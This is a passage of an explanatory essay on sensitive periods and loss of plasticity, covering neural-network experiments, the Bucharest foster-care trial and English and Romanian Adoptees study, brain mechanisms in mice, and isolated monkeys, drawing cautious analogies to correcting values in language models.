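Experiments on plasticity usually switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou trained a small network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, then a new set of random labels for the same pictures, and so on. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 rounds. They then made the change gradual by fading each set of labels into an even mixture of all possible answers, then into the next set. Accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout when they used steps of 2 percent, but steps of 50 percent helped only partly.

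The proposed explanation is that a small change in the task moves the loss minimum only slightly, so the network can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck at a worse solution. Fading out the old labels also makes the network unlearn them before it learns new ones, which might help by itself. But unlearning can't be the whole explanation, because gradually replacing the old examples with new ones also worked, including on artificial language tasks. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the language model was a single block of an already small model.

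Gradual change also seems to help at a more realistic scale. Instruction tuning normally replaces broad pretraining text with a narrow set of examples all at once. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares this with shifting gradually from one objective to the other, and with mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. Both alternatives reduced the harm from overtraining, and the models still learned to follow instructions well. The harm therefore depends on how developers move a model to its new task as well as on how long they trained it beforehand.

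Larger networks may cope better with unsuitable early data because they have more units to spare. Harwani and Zheng trained image networks first on random labels and then on correct ones, and compared the units the networks used most after each stage. The overlap was greatest in small networks, which were also the ones with lasting damage. Large networks mostly used different units for the later task.

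Harwani and Zheng's remedy is to introduce later material sooner. They replaced 30 percent of all training steps with a sample of the English text that would otherwise come mainly in the second half of training. Models with 1 billion weights that had started on code, maths, German or Finnish then became better at English and better overall. Part of the gain in English came from having about 50 percent more training steps on English. Even the largest models were trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, thousands of times less than a deployed model of the same size would be.

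### What long training predicts about values

If loss of plasticity applies to values, a model that has trained for a very long time should have values that are harder to correct and also harder to corrupt. The difficulty would depend more on how long the model had trained than on what it learned first, so a bad value picked up halfway through pretraining could be as hard to remove at the end as one from the first day. The equivalent in people would be for all attitudes to become harder to change with age, including those formed in adulthood.

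Dohare and colleagues' finding that the order of the classes made no difference weakly supports this prediction. The support is weak because every class stayed in the training data and the right answers never changed, so the network never had to give up something it had learned early. Harwani and Zheng's results are evidence against the prediction, since in small networks the content of the early data did affect what came later. But their early data were unrelated to the later task, whereas a bad value would be opposed to its correction.

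If a model couldn't fit examples of honest behaviour, its developers would see this during training. If it fitted them but failed to generalise, it would be honest in situations like those examples and keep its old habits elsewhere, so its developers would need to test it in situations unlike the training examples.

For today's language models, fragility may be a greater concern than loss of plasticity. The losses of plasticity measured so far in language models are small enough that they would probably slow a correction rather than prevent it. But if long pretraining followed by a falling learning rate makes a model easier to change, a successful correction could unintentionally damage good values. Developers could reduce that risk by introducing the correction gradually and mixing in earlier training material, provided that material doesn't teach the bad value again.

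Researchers could adapt the Vietnamese test to separate the effect of training length from that of early content. They would train several models on the same bad material, some early and some late, and save copies after different amounts of further training. They would then train every copy on the same corrective examples and, in a separate run, on the same harmful ones. If training length is what matters, the copies trained longer should change less in both runs, and the timing of the bad material should make little difference. If early content matters more, models given the bad material early should change less under correction than models given it late, even after equal amounts of training.

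## Children raised in institutions and the age at which they left

Researchers can copy a model and train each copy differently, but they cannot do this with a child. The closest substitute is a trial in Bucharest that randomly assigned half of a group of institutionalised children to foster families. Another study followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages. The two studies provide some of the best evidence on how far people recover from a lack of care in infancy.

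### The Bucharest trial

In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children under 31 months old from the city's six institutions for young children. They had entered the institutions at about three months old on average. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2015), in *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, put the ratio in these institutions at 12 children per caregiver. The project excluded children with recognisable genetic or neurological syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol exposure, which could have caused problems regardless of institutional care.

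The trial, led by Nelson and colleagues, randomly assigned 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first generally meant staying in the institution. The children were 22 months old on average, and the two groups were alike in age, size and development. Foster care had only recently become legal in Romania, so the project set up and paid for its own network of foster families. The trial also recruited 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

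The researchers tested the children at 30, 42 and 54 months, then handed the foster network to local government and tested the children again at 8, 12 and 16 years. They let children in the care-as-usual group leave the institutions, and many did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in an institution. The main analyses compare the groups as first assigned, wherever the children lived later. This keeps the benefit of random assignment but probably understates how much foster care helps, because many children in the other group eventually got families too.

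### Six months in an orphanage

British families began adopting children from Romanian orphanages soon after the communist government fell in 1989. The English and Romanian Adoptees study enrolled 165 of these children, along with 52 UK adoptees who had joined their new families before six months of age and had never been deprived. *Early severe institutional deprivation* (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions in the orphanages as poor to appalling, with bad food and hygiene and hardly any personal care. Most of the Romanian children had entered in their first few months and stayed for up to 43 months.

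The researchers assessed the adoptees at ages 4, 6, 11 and 15, and again at 22 to 25. They had data on about 90 percent at age 15 and 75 percent in adulthood, and those who dropped out resembled those who stayed. The adoptions were not randomized, so healthier or livelier babies may have left the institutions sooner. But unlike the Bucharest trial, the study includes children who left before six months of age, and it followed the adoptees for about twenty years in mostly well-off, committed families.

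Children who had spent less than six months in an orphanage did about as well as the UK adoptees. Those who had stayed longer were much more likely to have at least one of four problems: low IQ, inattention and overactivity, indiscriminate friendliness with strangers, and "quasi-autism". Quasi-autism resembles autism, but the children approach other people unusually readily and often have intense, narrow interests. About 16 percent of the Romanian sample had it, and all of those affected had spent more than six months in an orphanage.

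Attention problems linked to early deprivation can last into adulthood. Kennedy and colleagues found that 19 percent of the adoptees with more than six months of deprivation met the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at age 15, and 29 percent did in their early twenties. The rates for everyone else in the study were 5.6 and 3.8 percent. Beyond six months, a longer stay made no clear difference. Among the young adults, 34 percent of those who had spent 6 to 24 months in an orphanage had ADHD, compared with 23 percent of those who had spent longer. The group was so small that chance could easily explain this gap.

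*The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared the adoptees' lives in their early twenties.

| Outcome | Less than 6 months or none | More than 6 months, no quasi-autism | More than 6 months, quasi-autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in work, education or training | 11% | 26% | 59% |
| Used mental health services since mid-adolescence | 15% | 38% | 68% |
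| Ever in a romantic relationship | 88% | 86% | 57% |
| Average life satisfaction (5 to 25) | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

Most of the heavily deprived adoptees without quasi-autism were working or studying, and they were as satisfied with their lives as people with little or no deprivation. Even among those with quasi-autism, the difference in life satisfaction was small enough to be due to chance. These figures don't show how many people had no lasting problems, because the problems overlap only partly. About seven in ten of the heavily deprived young adults did not have ADHD, for example, but some of them had other difficulties.

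The problems may not form a single condition. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues (2011), whose team included a researcher from the adoptee study, concluded that the evidence did not yet convincingly show a distinct "postinstitutional syndrome".

Depression and anxiety were uncommon among the deprived adoptees as children but rose sharply as they became adults. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces the rise to unemployment and poor friendships, which followed from the adoptees' earlier problems. Early deprivation can therefore do lasting harm partly through the later experiences it leads to, much as a reinforcement learning agent that starts badly goes on to collect poor data.

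### Cut-off ages for foster care

In the Bucharest trial, the researchers looked for an age after which moving to a foster family helped less. Nelson and colleagues list these cut-offs:

| What the researchers measured | Cut-off age at placement |
|---|---|
| Repetitive movements | 12 months |
| Speaking and understanding language | 15 months |
| Heart-rhythm response to stress at age 12 | 18 months |
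| Social skills at age 8, rated by teachers | 20 months |
| Overall competence at age 12 | 20 months |
| Security and organisation of attachment | 24 months |
| IQ at 54 months | 24 months |
| Reading | 24 months |
| Response of the stress hormone cortisol at age 12 | 24 months |

Foster care also helped with other outcomes, including psychiatric symptoms and how well children got on with their peers, but the researchers found no cut-off age for these. It did little for ADHD or for most measures of planning and self-control. The institutions did not seem to have harmed children's ability to process faces and emotions.

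The brain also recovered unevenly. Ho and King (2021) report in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* that at age 8 both groups in the trial still had less grey matter in the cortex than children raised in families. But in the foster group, the volume of white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance connections, did not differ significantly from normal.

### Attachment and friendliness with strangers

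Infants usually form attachments to particular caregivers, whom they turn to for comfort, by seven to nine months. Researchers often measure attachment by watching how a child reacts when a caregiver leaves the room and comes back. In the Bucharest trial, children who had moved to foster families by 24 months were more securely attached at 42 months than those who moved later.

Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis note that a child in an institution may have no attachment to anyone, and that researchers using the test can mistake this for disorganised attachment.

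An earlier study of a Romanian institution compared an ordinary unit with one where fewer adults shared the care of each child. Attachment disorders were more common in the ordinary unit. They were less common among children whom a caregiver named as her favourite. Favourites may have been more sociable to begin with, but the finding suggests that a steady relationship with one adult can help even inside an institution.

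Severe neglect can lead to two different patterns of behaviour. Some children withdraw and don't seek or accept comfort. Others are indiscriminately friendly. They approach strangers too readily, ask intrusive questions and seem unaware of social boundaries.

Withdrawal fades faster than friendliness. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* (Kliewer-Neumann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) followed 55 German children aged one to six through their first year with a new foster family. Between about 11 weeks and six months after the move, the average withdrawal score halved, from 0.83 to 0.42 on a 10-point scale, and the friendliness score fell by a third, from 1.90 to 1.27 on an 8-point scale. Neither score fell significantly after that. Attachment became more secure over the same year, though many of the children were well past their second birthday. But the study had no comparison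 group and the symptoms were mild at the start, so it can't show how severely deprived children would do.

In the Bucharest children too, withdrawal faded soon after a move to a family, while indiscriminate friendliness faded more slowly. Children who moved earlier were less indiscriminately friendly, at least until age 8. Among the adoptees, indiscriminate friendliness often lasted into adulthood. Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, combined it with autism-type symptoms in a single score. They found a correlation of 0.70 between scores at age 15 and in the early twenties, compared with 0.30 for emotional problems.

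Kliewer-Neumann and colleagues found no significant link between friendliness with strangers and attachment security at any point. A child can therefore bond securely with a foster mother and still be too trusting of strangers, so recovery in one part of social life doesn't guarantee recovery in another.

One possible reason is that withdrawal is mostly a missing response, which a reliable caregiver can supply, while friendliness with every adult may be learned. Such friendliness is a good way to get attention in an institution where staff come and go, and it often still works outside. If it is learned, it would resemble the "legacy features" in Igl and colleagues' networks. This is speculative, since none of these studies tested whether strangers' responses keep the behaviour going.

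### Callousness and empathy

Callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt, empathy or concern for others, are the closest thing to a measure of moral character in these studies. Children with these traits are more likely to be aggressive and to break the law later, though the traits can change and many of these children do not become psychopaths.

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports on callous-unemotional traits in the Bucharest trial when the children were nearly 13. The data covered 95 of the original 136 children and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children who had lived in institutions scored higher on average than those who had not. Boys assigned to foster care scored lower than boys assigned to care as usual.

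The benefit is less certain than this suggests. In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of 22 studies, Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) report that average scores did not differ significantly between the foster and care-as-usual groups when boys and girls were combined. Children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off, which was apparently two standard deviations above the average. Only a handful of children in a sample this size would normally score that high, so a few different ratings could change the ratio a lot.

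How foster parents behaved may matter more than the move itself. Humphreys and colleagues found that the benefit for boys was linked to how well caregivers had responded to the boys' distress at 42 months, but not to caregivers' warmth. This would make sense if children learn concern for others partly from having someone notice when they are upset. But the trial did not randomly assign styles of care, and some boys may have been easier to comfort.

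Parents' ratings of the adoptees at age 15 were also above the usual cut-off for callous-unemotional traits, but the teenagers' ratings of themselves were not. The teenagers may have understated their callousness. Their parents may also have mistaken social difficulties for a lack of concern, since parents' ratings were higher for adoptees with quasi-autism. A teenager who doesn't notice that a friend is upset can look uncaring, but needs a different kind of help from one who notices and doesn't care.

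The amount of deprivation doesn't clearly explain these traits. Pasalich and colleagues report no significant link between the adoptees' callousness and how long they spent in an institution. They discuss another explanation, that some children learn to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect. If so, children who seem callous may still be capable of feeling.

There is little evidence on whether later teaching helps. Pasalich and colleagues found one randomised trial that tried to build empathy directly, a six-week compassion course for American teenagers in foster care. Those who took it did not rate themselves as less callous than those on the waiting list did. Six weeks is short, though, and because of a data collection error there were no parents' ratings from after the course.

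### Conduct and anger

Conduct improved more clearly with foster care. Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024), in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, measured how easily the Bucharest children became angry at age 16, on a scale from 0 to 12. Those assigned to care as usual averaged 3.8, those assigned to foster care 2.6 and those who had never been in an institution 1.3. About fourteen years after the children had moved, foster care had closed roughly half of the gap with those who had never been in an institution.

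Foster care also seemed to protect children from the effects of later stress. In *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019) counted the stressful events children had experienced up to age 12, such as a death in the family, and measured their aggression and rule-breaking at 16. In the care-as-usual group, children who had experienced more stressful events behaved worse at 16, even after the researchers accounted for their behavior at 12. The foster group showed almost no such link.

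In the Bucharest trial, children with more callous-unemotional traits had more conduct problems at 12, but the adoptee study found no significant link at 15 after accounting for IQ and ADHD. The adoptees with ADHD also had unusually few conduct problems. So severe early neglect can leave someone with serious social difficulties without making them cruel or dishonest.

### Age at leaving or length of stay

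Zeanah (2003), describing the design of the Bucharest trial, hoped it would help answer questions about the timing of deprivation. The trial assigned children to foster families at random, so it shows that family care improved many outcomes. But it did not randomize the age at which a child moved, so comparisons between early and late movers are much weaker evidence about timing.

Children who moved later had usually been deprived for longer, because almost all had entered an institution in early infancy. Ho and King make the same point about the adoptees. Achille and colleagues could separate the effects of age and duration in neural networks by blurring the training images for a fixed period and varying when that period began, but an equivalent experiment on children would be unethical.

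Children who moved later had also spent less time with their foster families when the researchers tested them. At 54 months, a child who had moved at 12 months had been in foster care for 42 months, and one who had moved at 30 months for only 24. By age 12, the figures were 132 and 114 months, a much smaller difference in proportion. If the advantage of moving early comes from spending more time in a good family, it should shrink with age. The IQ advantage did shrink. Children who moved before 24 months were ahead at 54 months, but the timing of the move had no effect on IQ at age 8 or 12.

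The project had an advantage over an ordinary adoption study because it took nearly every eligible child then living in the institutions, so a child's age at the move depended partly on when they happened to be born. But the older children were those who had not already gone home or been adopted, and they may have differed in other ways. In Wade and colleagues' sample, boys had moved to foster care later than girls on average and also had more behaviour problems.

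Some cut-offs must rest on very few children. In the same sample, the average age at the move was 23.4 months, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If ages followed a bell curve, only about 3 of the 68 foster children would have moved before 12 months and about 7 before 15 months. The real numbers may be somewhat higher, but the cut-offs for repetitive movements and language are clearly less reliable than those at 24 months, which divide the group roughly in half. Researchers who compare several ages on many outcomes also risk finding apparent cut-offs by chance.

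A better test would use the random assignment to measure how much foster care helped compared with care as usual, separately for children who entered the trial young and those who entered older. A bigger benefit for the younger children would be hard to explain by differences in who remained in the institutions, because those differences would affect both the foster care and usual care groups. The test still couldn't separate the effect of age from the effect of the length of deprivation.

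In later results from the trial, outcomes were often more closely related to total time in institutions than to the age at which children left. At 16, irritability was unrelated to the age at which foster children had moved, but it was higher in those who had spent more of their lives in institutions. Wade and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between age at the move and behaviour problems at 12 or 16. However, the link with time in institutions doesn't establish that longer stays caused irritability, since families may have been less willing to take in or keep an angry child.

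In the adoptee study, by contrast, children who had spent three years in an orphanage did not do much worse than those who had spent one, so harm does not seem to have simply built up month by month. The sudden rise in risk at six months looks more like the effect of missing some essential experience at a particular age. But this doesn't mean the chance to recover ends at six months, because every child in the Bucharest trial was at least about that old when foster care began, and many still benefited.

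The threshold may also depend on how bad the conditions were. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* describes a similar jump in risk at six months for Romanian children but at 18 months for Russian ones. A sensitive period fixed by age alone should not differ by a year between countries, whereas children in worse institutions would reach a threshold for total deprivation sooner. The children and the tests also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

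The two main studies also have different results for children who left after six months. In the adoptee study, there was little extra risk with each further month in an institution, while in the Bucharest trial, children who moved before 24 months did better on several measures than those who moved later. Both studies are small for measuring the effect of age at leaving, and either could be misleading.

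Researchers from both projects have been fairly cautious about this. *Sensitive Periods*, a 2011 review, concluded that a stay of no more than four to six months in an institution usually carries no significant long-term risk. For longer stays, it called the evidence for sensitive periods less compelling and said only that leaving earlier is better. Like Knudsen, it argued that sensitive periods in brain circuits may not be visible in behaviour. But if the lack of an age cut-off in behaviour isn't evidence against sensitive periods, researchers need to find them in the circuits themselves.

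Nelson and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect of timing on IQ disappeared. Years in a good family may have built other brain circuits that compensated for the early damage, as happened in Knudsen's owls. Or deprivation may have kept the sensitive period open longer, so children who moved late could still catch up. They also accept that children who moved early may have stopped gaining while the others caught up. Whichever is right, the early disadvantage in IQ was not permanent, so 24 months was not the end of a critical period. Stress responses may not be fixed at that age either, since they recovered at puberty in cases described in the next section.

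The benefits of foster care lasted much better than the effects of its timing. Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, describes a 2023 analysis that pooled nearly two decades of results from the trial and found that the benefits stayed stable into adolescence, with IQ among the outcomes that improved most. Because the analysis pooled many outcomes, a chance result on any one of them counts for less. This strengthens the case for foster care but doesn't settle whether a particular age matters.

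Experiments on monkeys give better evidence that age matters. Nelson and colleagues describe studies in which researchers removed mothers from their infants' social groups one week, one month or three months after birth. The earlier they removed the mother, the more disturbed the infant's behaviour became, and many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood. These experiments still have a similar flaw, because infants who lost their mothers earlier also had less mothering in total.

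Harlow and his colleagues raised other infant monkeys apart from their mothers, some in complete isolation, and found that time with younger monkeys seemed to reverse many of the effects. An unusual remedy can thus work where ordinary company does not. Adoption generally improves a child's life, but it may not provide the particular experience needed to correct a lasting social problem. The adoptees' difficulties may therefore be more treatable than their persistence suggests.

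### Missing care and wrong values

These studies suggest that a child deprived of care can recover many social capacities, but unevenly. The child may become securely attached and less angry while remaining too friendly with strangers. The nearest equivalent to this deprivation for a language model would be training data without examples of people responding to one another's distress. Later training might improve some of the model's social behaviours and leave others unchanged, so developers would need to test each one separately. Humphreys and colleagues' finding about boys suggests that examples of someone responding well to distress might help more than examples of general warmth.

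The studies provide much less evidence about whether wrong values can be replaced. The researchers did not measure whether the institutions, besides neglecting the children, had taught them to admire cruelty or despise some group of people. They also did not ask the children what they thought was right or whom they felt they should help. The children's values can't be inferred from their social skills, because a person can be poor at noticing distress and still believe firmly in helping others.

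It isn't clear whether wrong values would be easier or harder to correct than the effects of neglect. The experiments with swapped labels suggest they might be easier. But if Nelson and colleagues are right that deprivation can keep a sensitive period open, neglected children may stay unusually ready to learn from a new family. Like the songbirds that memorised an abnormal song, a child who has spent those years learning the wrong values might not have that advantage.

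## How sensitive periods close and reopen in the brain

Nelson and colleagues' idea that deprivation can hold a sensitive period open makes sense only if experience normally helps to close it, as it does in the visual cortex of mice. Neuroscientists have traced much of the process there and found that adult brains keep much of their early ability to change but suppress it. Several treatments can lift this suppression.

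### Brakes on plasticity

Hensch (2018), in *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods*, describes how the window for closing one eye opens and ends. Most of the evidence comes from mice, and the steps are roughly these:

1. Fast inhibitory cells, which quieten their neighbours, mature. This opens the window, because the cortex is less plastic before these cells work properly.
2. Inhibition keeps getting stronger, until it limits change instead of helping it.
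3. Perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars, form around the inhibitory cells and make it harder for connections to form or disappear.
4. Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, gives off signals that restrict new growth. They act on cells through the Nogo receptor.
5. Cells make more Lynx1, a protein that weakens the effect of acetylcholine, a chemical the brain releases during attention.

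Drugs that strengthen inhibition can open a sensitive period early. According to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, removing an enzyme that makes the brain's main inhibitory chemical can delay its opening permanently.

The best evidence that the later steps act as brakes is that plasticity returns, or never leaves, when researchers remove them.

| Brake | How researchers removed it | What happened in adulthood |
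|---|---|---|
| Strong inhibition | Drugs that weaken inhibition | Closing one eye shifted the cortex again |
| Perineuronal nets | An enzyme that breaks them down | The cortex could shift, and poor sight could recover |
| Myelin signals | Breeding mice without the Nogo receptor | Sight recovered by itself after a long closure |
| Lynx1 | Deleting its gene | Sight could recover at any age |

Living conditions also affect the brakes on plasticity. Mice that grow up in large cages with company, exercise and plenty to explore stay plastic as adults, and a period of total darkness restores plasticity in animals that have lost it. Both treatments weaken inhibition. Standard laboratory cages may therefore make adult mice look less able to change than they are, as caging did with Knudsen's owls.

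In 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School found one way that experience closes the sensitive period, according to Neuroscience News' *Cortisol Pathway Discovered to Close Early Brain Plasticity*. Light makes young mice release corticosterone, their version of the stress hormone cortisol. The hormone switches on more than 100 genes in astrocytes, a type of support cell, which helps the nets mature. In mice raised in the dark, the pathway stayed inactive and the steps toward closure did not happen. When the researchers removed the hormone's receptors from adult mice, they found signs that the sensitive period had reopened.

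The same pathway appears in human brain cells during infancy and peaks around adolescence. This finding comes from an existing dataset of gene activity, so it does not show that cortisol closes sensitive periods in people. The Harvard group has not yet studied how early stress affects the pathway, even in mice, so its work is not evidence that stress closes children's sensitive periods too soon.

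Nets also help end sensitive periods in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and fear, according to *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021). The timing of sensitive periods varies a lot. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal- and Lateral-Eyed Mammals With Induced-Binocular Vision Dysfunction* reports that the sensitive period for the effects of closing one eye ends at about five or six weeks in mice, while children can develop a lazy eye until they are about eight. Hensch adds that plasticity in human sight seems to decline gradually rather than end abruptly. Moral attitudes probably depend on many brain areas with different timetables, so the visual cortex is a poor guide to when they become harder to change.

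### Why closing could be useful

A brain that stays highly plastic can lose good connections as well as bad ones, and rebuilding them takes energy. Evolutionary models offer another reason for plasticity to decline, since an experienced animal has less to learn from each new event.

Suppose a young animal needs to know how often its surroundings are safe. At first it has no information, so it treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n cues, of which k indicated safety, its best estimate is

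(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After two safe cues, the estimate is 3/4 (0.75), and one sign of danger lowers it to 3/5 (0.60). After 20 safe cues, the estimate is 21/22 (about 0.95), and one sign of danger lowers it only to 21/23 (about 0.91).

The rule can also take the form of a learning step, with the cue equal to 1 for safety and 0 for danger:

new estimate = old estimate + (cue − old estimate) / (n + 3)

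The fraction 1/(n + 3) acts as a learning rate. It falls from 1/5 after two cues to 1/23 after 20, even though the animal has no internal clock and no brakes on plasticity, but it never reaches zero. Twenty signs of danger would bring the older animal's estimate back to 0.5, just as two would for the younger one. On this account, correcting an early lesson takes about as much evidence as learning it did.

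*An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) covers a more realistic problem. Its simulated animals live in a place that is either safe or dangerous, and receive one imperfect cue about which it is in each of 20 periods. After each cue, an animal can build one body part suited to safety, build one suited to danger, or wait. It can't undo what it has built, and parts that don't suit the place reduce its fitness. An animal that waits gets better information but has less time left to build.

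The researchers worked out the best strategy, then simulated 10,000 pairs of identical twins, separated them at various ages and gave them opposite cues. The more the twins diverged after a separation, the more plastic they had been at that age. When cues became less reliable with age, sensitive periods came only early in life. Sensitive periods came later in life only when cues became more reliable with age.

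The reason is that a reliable cue can outweigh a lot of earlier evidence. Cues in the model were right between 55 and 95 percent of the time, and one cue at the top of that range carries about as much weight as 15 agreeing cues at the bottom. Walasek and colleagues suggest that people may learn more about their adult social standing from adolescent friendships than from anything they experienced as small children. If so, attitudes toward peers could have a later sensitive period than attitudes learned from parents, though nobody has tested this with the model.

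In earlier models, animals that become certain sooner usually lose plasticity sooner. This could explain why mice raised in the dark and songbirds that hear no song stay able to learn for longer, and perhaps why neglected children might too.

These models show what would be useful and don't describe what brains do. Walasek and colleagues also assume that an animal's surroundings never change during its life, so their model leaves out changes such as a child moving from an orphanage to a family or leaving a town where everyone despises some group.

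### Childhood as a high learning rate

The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* that childhood resembles the start of a training run, when the learning rate is high. His example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was upset when it burst, and still hates tomatoes in his thirties. A large update may have given the boy what Alexander calls a trapped prior, a belief so strong that it affects how he perceives every later experience. As an adult, he can no longer make an update large enough to correct it.

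Alexander offers no data for this conjecture, and he admits that it doesn't explain why the tomato had a lasting effect when his own childhood fear of drowning at a beach did not. A high learning rate should make bad lessons easier to unlearn as well as to learn, as long as the correction comes early enough. The cousin's dislike may have lasted mainly because he stopped eating tomatoes and so never had a good one.

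The comparison also depends on the training schedule. With a constant learning rate of 1/5, a learner whose estimate began at 0.5 would reach 0.99 after 20 safe cues, and one sign of danger would then lower it to 0.80, because each new experience gets the same weight late in training as at the start. Models such as K2-Horizon, whose rate stays constant for long stretches of pretraining, are closer to this learner than to Alexander's picture of childhood.

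### Isolated monkeys and younger companions

Sometimes the right experience is enough, without treating the brain. In *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, Harlow and Suomi (1971) studied four male rhesus monkeys that had lived alone for their first six months. Such monkeys normally huddle, rock and clasp themselves, and hardly play. The researchers paired them with four normal three-month-old females, which they called therapists.

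The monkeys lived in separate compartments and met for two hours a day, three days a week. After a month, they also began to meet in a playroom. At first the isolated males huddled in a corner and the young females clung to them. Within a week the males were clinging back, and within two weeks they were joining in play. After six months, the males rocked and made other repetitive movements no more than the females did. By the age of one, they explored, moved around and played about as much as the females.

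Imitation doesn't fully explain the recovery. Young female monkeys mostly chase each other, while males wrestle, and the isolated males ended up playing mostly like males.

Other companions had helped much less. In earlier experiments, normal monkeys of the same age often attacked the isolated ones. Over eight months, the isolated monkeys recovered only slightly, and mainly when interacting with each other. Isolated monkeys given heated cloth dummies to cling to became calmer, but their play stayed clumsy. Harlow and Suomi think the younger monkeys helped because they offered contact without aggression, and because their play started simple and became more complex as the isolated monkeys improved. Gradual change also helped Liu and Mou's networks.

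The experiment treated only four monkeys and had no untreated group for comparison. The monkeys were also still young. Monkeys isolated for a whole year had shown no recovery with normal companions of their own age, and Harlow and Suomi did not know how old an isolated monkey could be and still benefit from younger companions. The experiment therefore shows that six months of isolation need not cause permanent damage, but it does not show that a sensitive period had closed and then reopened.

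Some evidence from adults comes from females raised without mothers. Most ignored or abused their first babies. But some babies kept trying to cling, and from about the fourth month their mothers punished them less. Mothers that came to accept their first baby were adequate or good with later ones, while most that had rejected the first for six months stayed bad mothers. Even the improved mothers still had abnormal sexual behaviour, so they had recovered only the behaviour that their babies had prompted.

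### Adult mice given MDMA and other psychedelics

Drugs can restore in adult mice a form of social learning that normally fades after adolescence. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, kept each mouse for 24 hours with its cage mates on one kind of bedding and for 24 hours alone on another, then measured which bedding it preferred. Among more than 300 males tested at 14 ages, the preference for the bedding they had shared peaked at 42 days of age and had disappeared by 98 days. Females showed a broadly similar pattern.

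The researchers then gave adult males a single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) and began the test two days later. The 11 mice that received it learned to prefer the social bedding, while the 13 that received salt water did not. The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. It did not occur if the mice were alone when they received the drug. Cocaine did not have this effect, so a drug being pleasurable is not enough to produce it.

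MDMA seems to work by releasing oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in a brain area that handles reward. Blocking oxytocin there prevented the effect, and using light to stimulate the nerve endings that release it had the same effect as the drug.

Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) found in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* that four other drugs also reopened the window in mice. Drugs whose effects last longer in people kept the window open longer in mice.

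| Drug | How long its immediate effects last in people | Last test at which mice still learned | First test at which they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30–120 minutes | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | 4 weeks | None found |

The researchers compared gene activity when the window was open and when it was closed. Activity differed in 65 genes, and many of the most affected help build or remodel the material around cells. Perineuronal nets consist of such material, so psychedelics may release some of the same brakes as the treatments for sight. On this basis, the researchers speculate that the drugs could be a "master key" for many critical periods. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* (Lepow, Morishita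 and Yehuda, 2021) had already called that unlikely, because different critical periods probably depend on different mechanisms.

These results are only distantly related to human values. A preference for one kind of bedding is a simple association, and age explained only about 11 percent of the variation in it. The 2023 experiments used only male mice from one inbred strain. Nardou and colleagues call the window a critical period, but "sensitive period" is the safer term because they did not show that mice isolated in adolescence suffer lasting harm.

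The evidence in people is indirect. *Bedside to bench*, a 2023 review, describes a proposal that a reopened critical period for social learning explains why some autistic adults with social anxiety improved after therapy with MDMA. But the therapy itself, or lower anxiety, could also explain the improvement. Lepow and colleagues noted that researchers had no test to detect a reopened critical period in a person. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether a successful treatment worked by reopening one.

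### Stress responses at puberty

Some systems may become more adjustable again without treatment. Children who spent their early lives in institutions often release unusually little cortisol under stress. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* suggests that an early sensitive period for the stress system may close between about 18 months and two years of age, and that puberty may open another. In animals, puberty rather than age increases plasticity.

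Gunnar and colleagues tested this idea in a 2019 study that followed adopted children through puberty. As the children developed, their weak cortisol responses became more like those of children raised by their birth families. In the Bucharest trial, by contrast, children's cortisol responses at age 12 still depended on how old they were when they moved. The two findings are compatible because many 12-year-olds are still in the middle of puberty.

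Human evidence for this recalibration was still limited in 2025. *Assessing the stability of psychobiological stress reactivity during adolescence* found some support in studies that compared different children and in studies that followed the same children over time, but mainly for those who had moved from institutions to supportive homes. Researchers cannot assign children to go through puberty or not, so other changes at the same age could explain the results.

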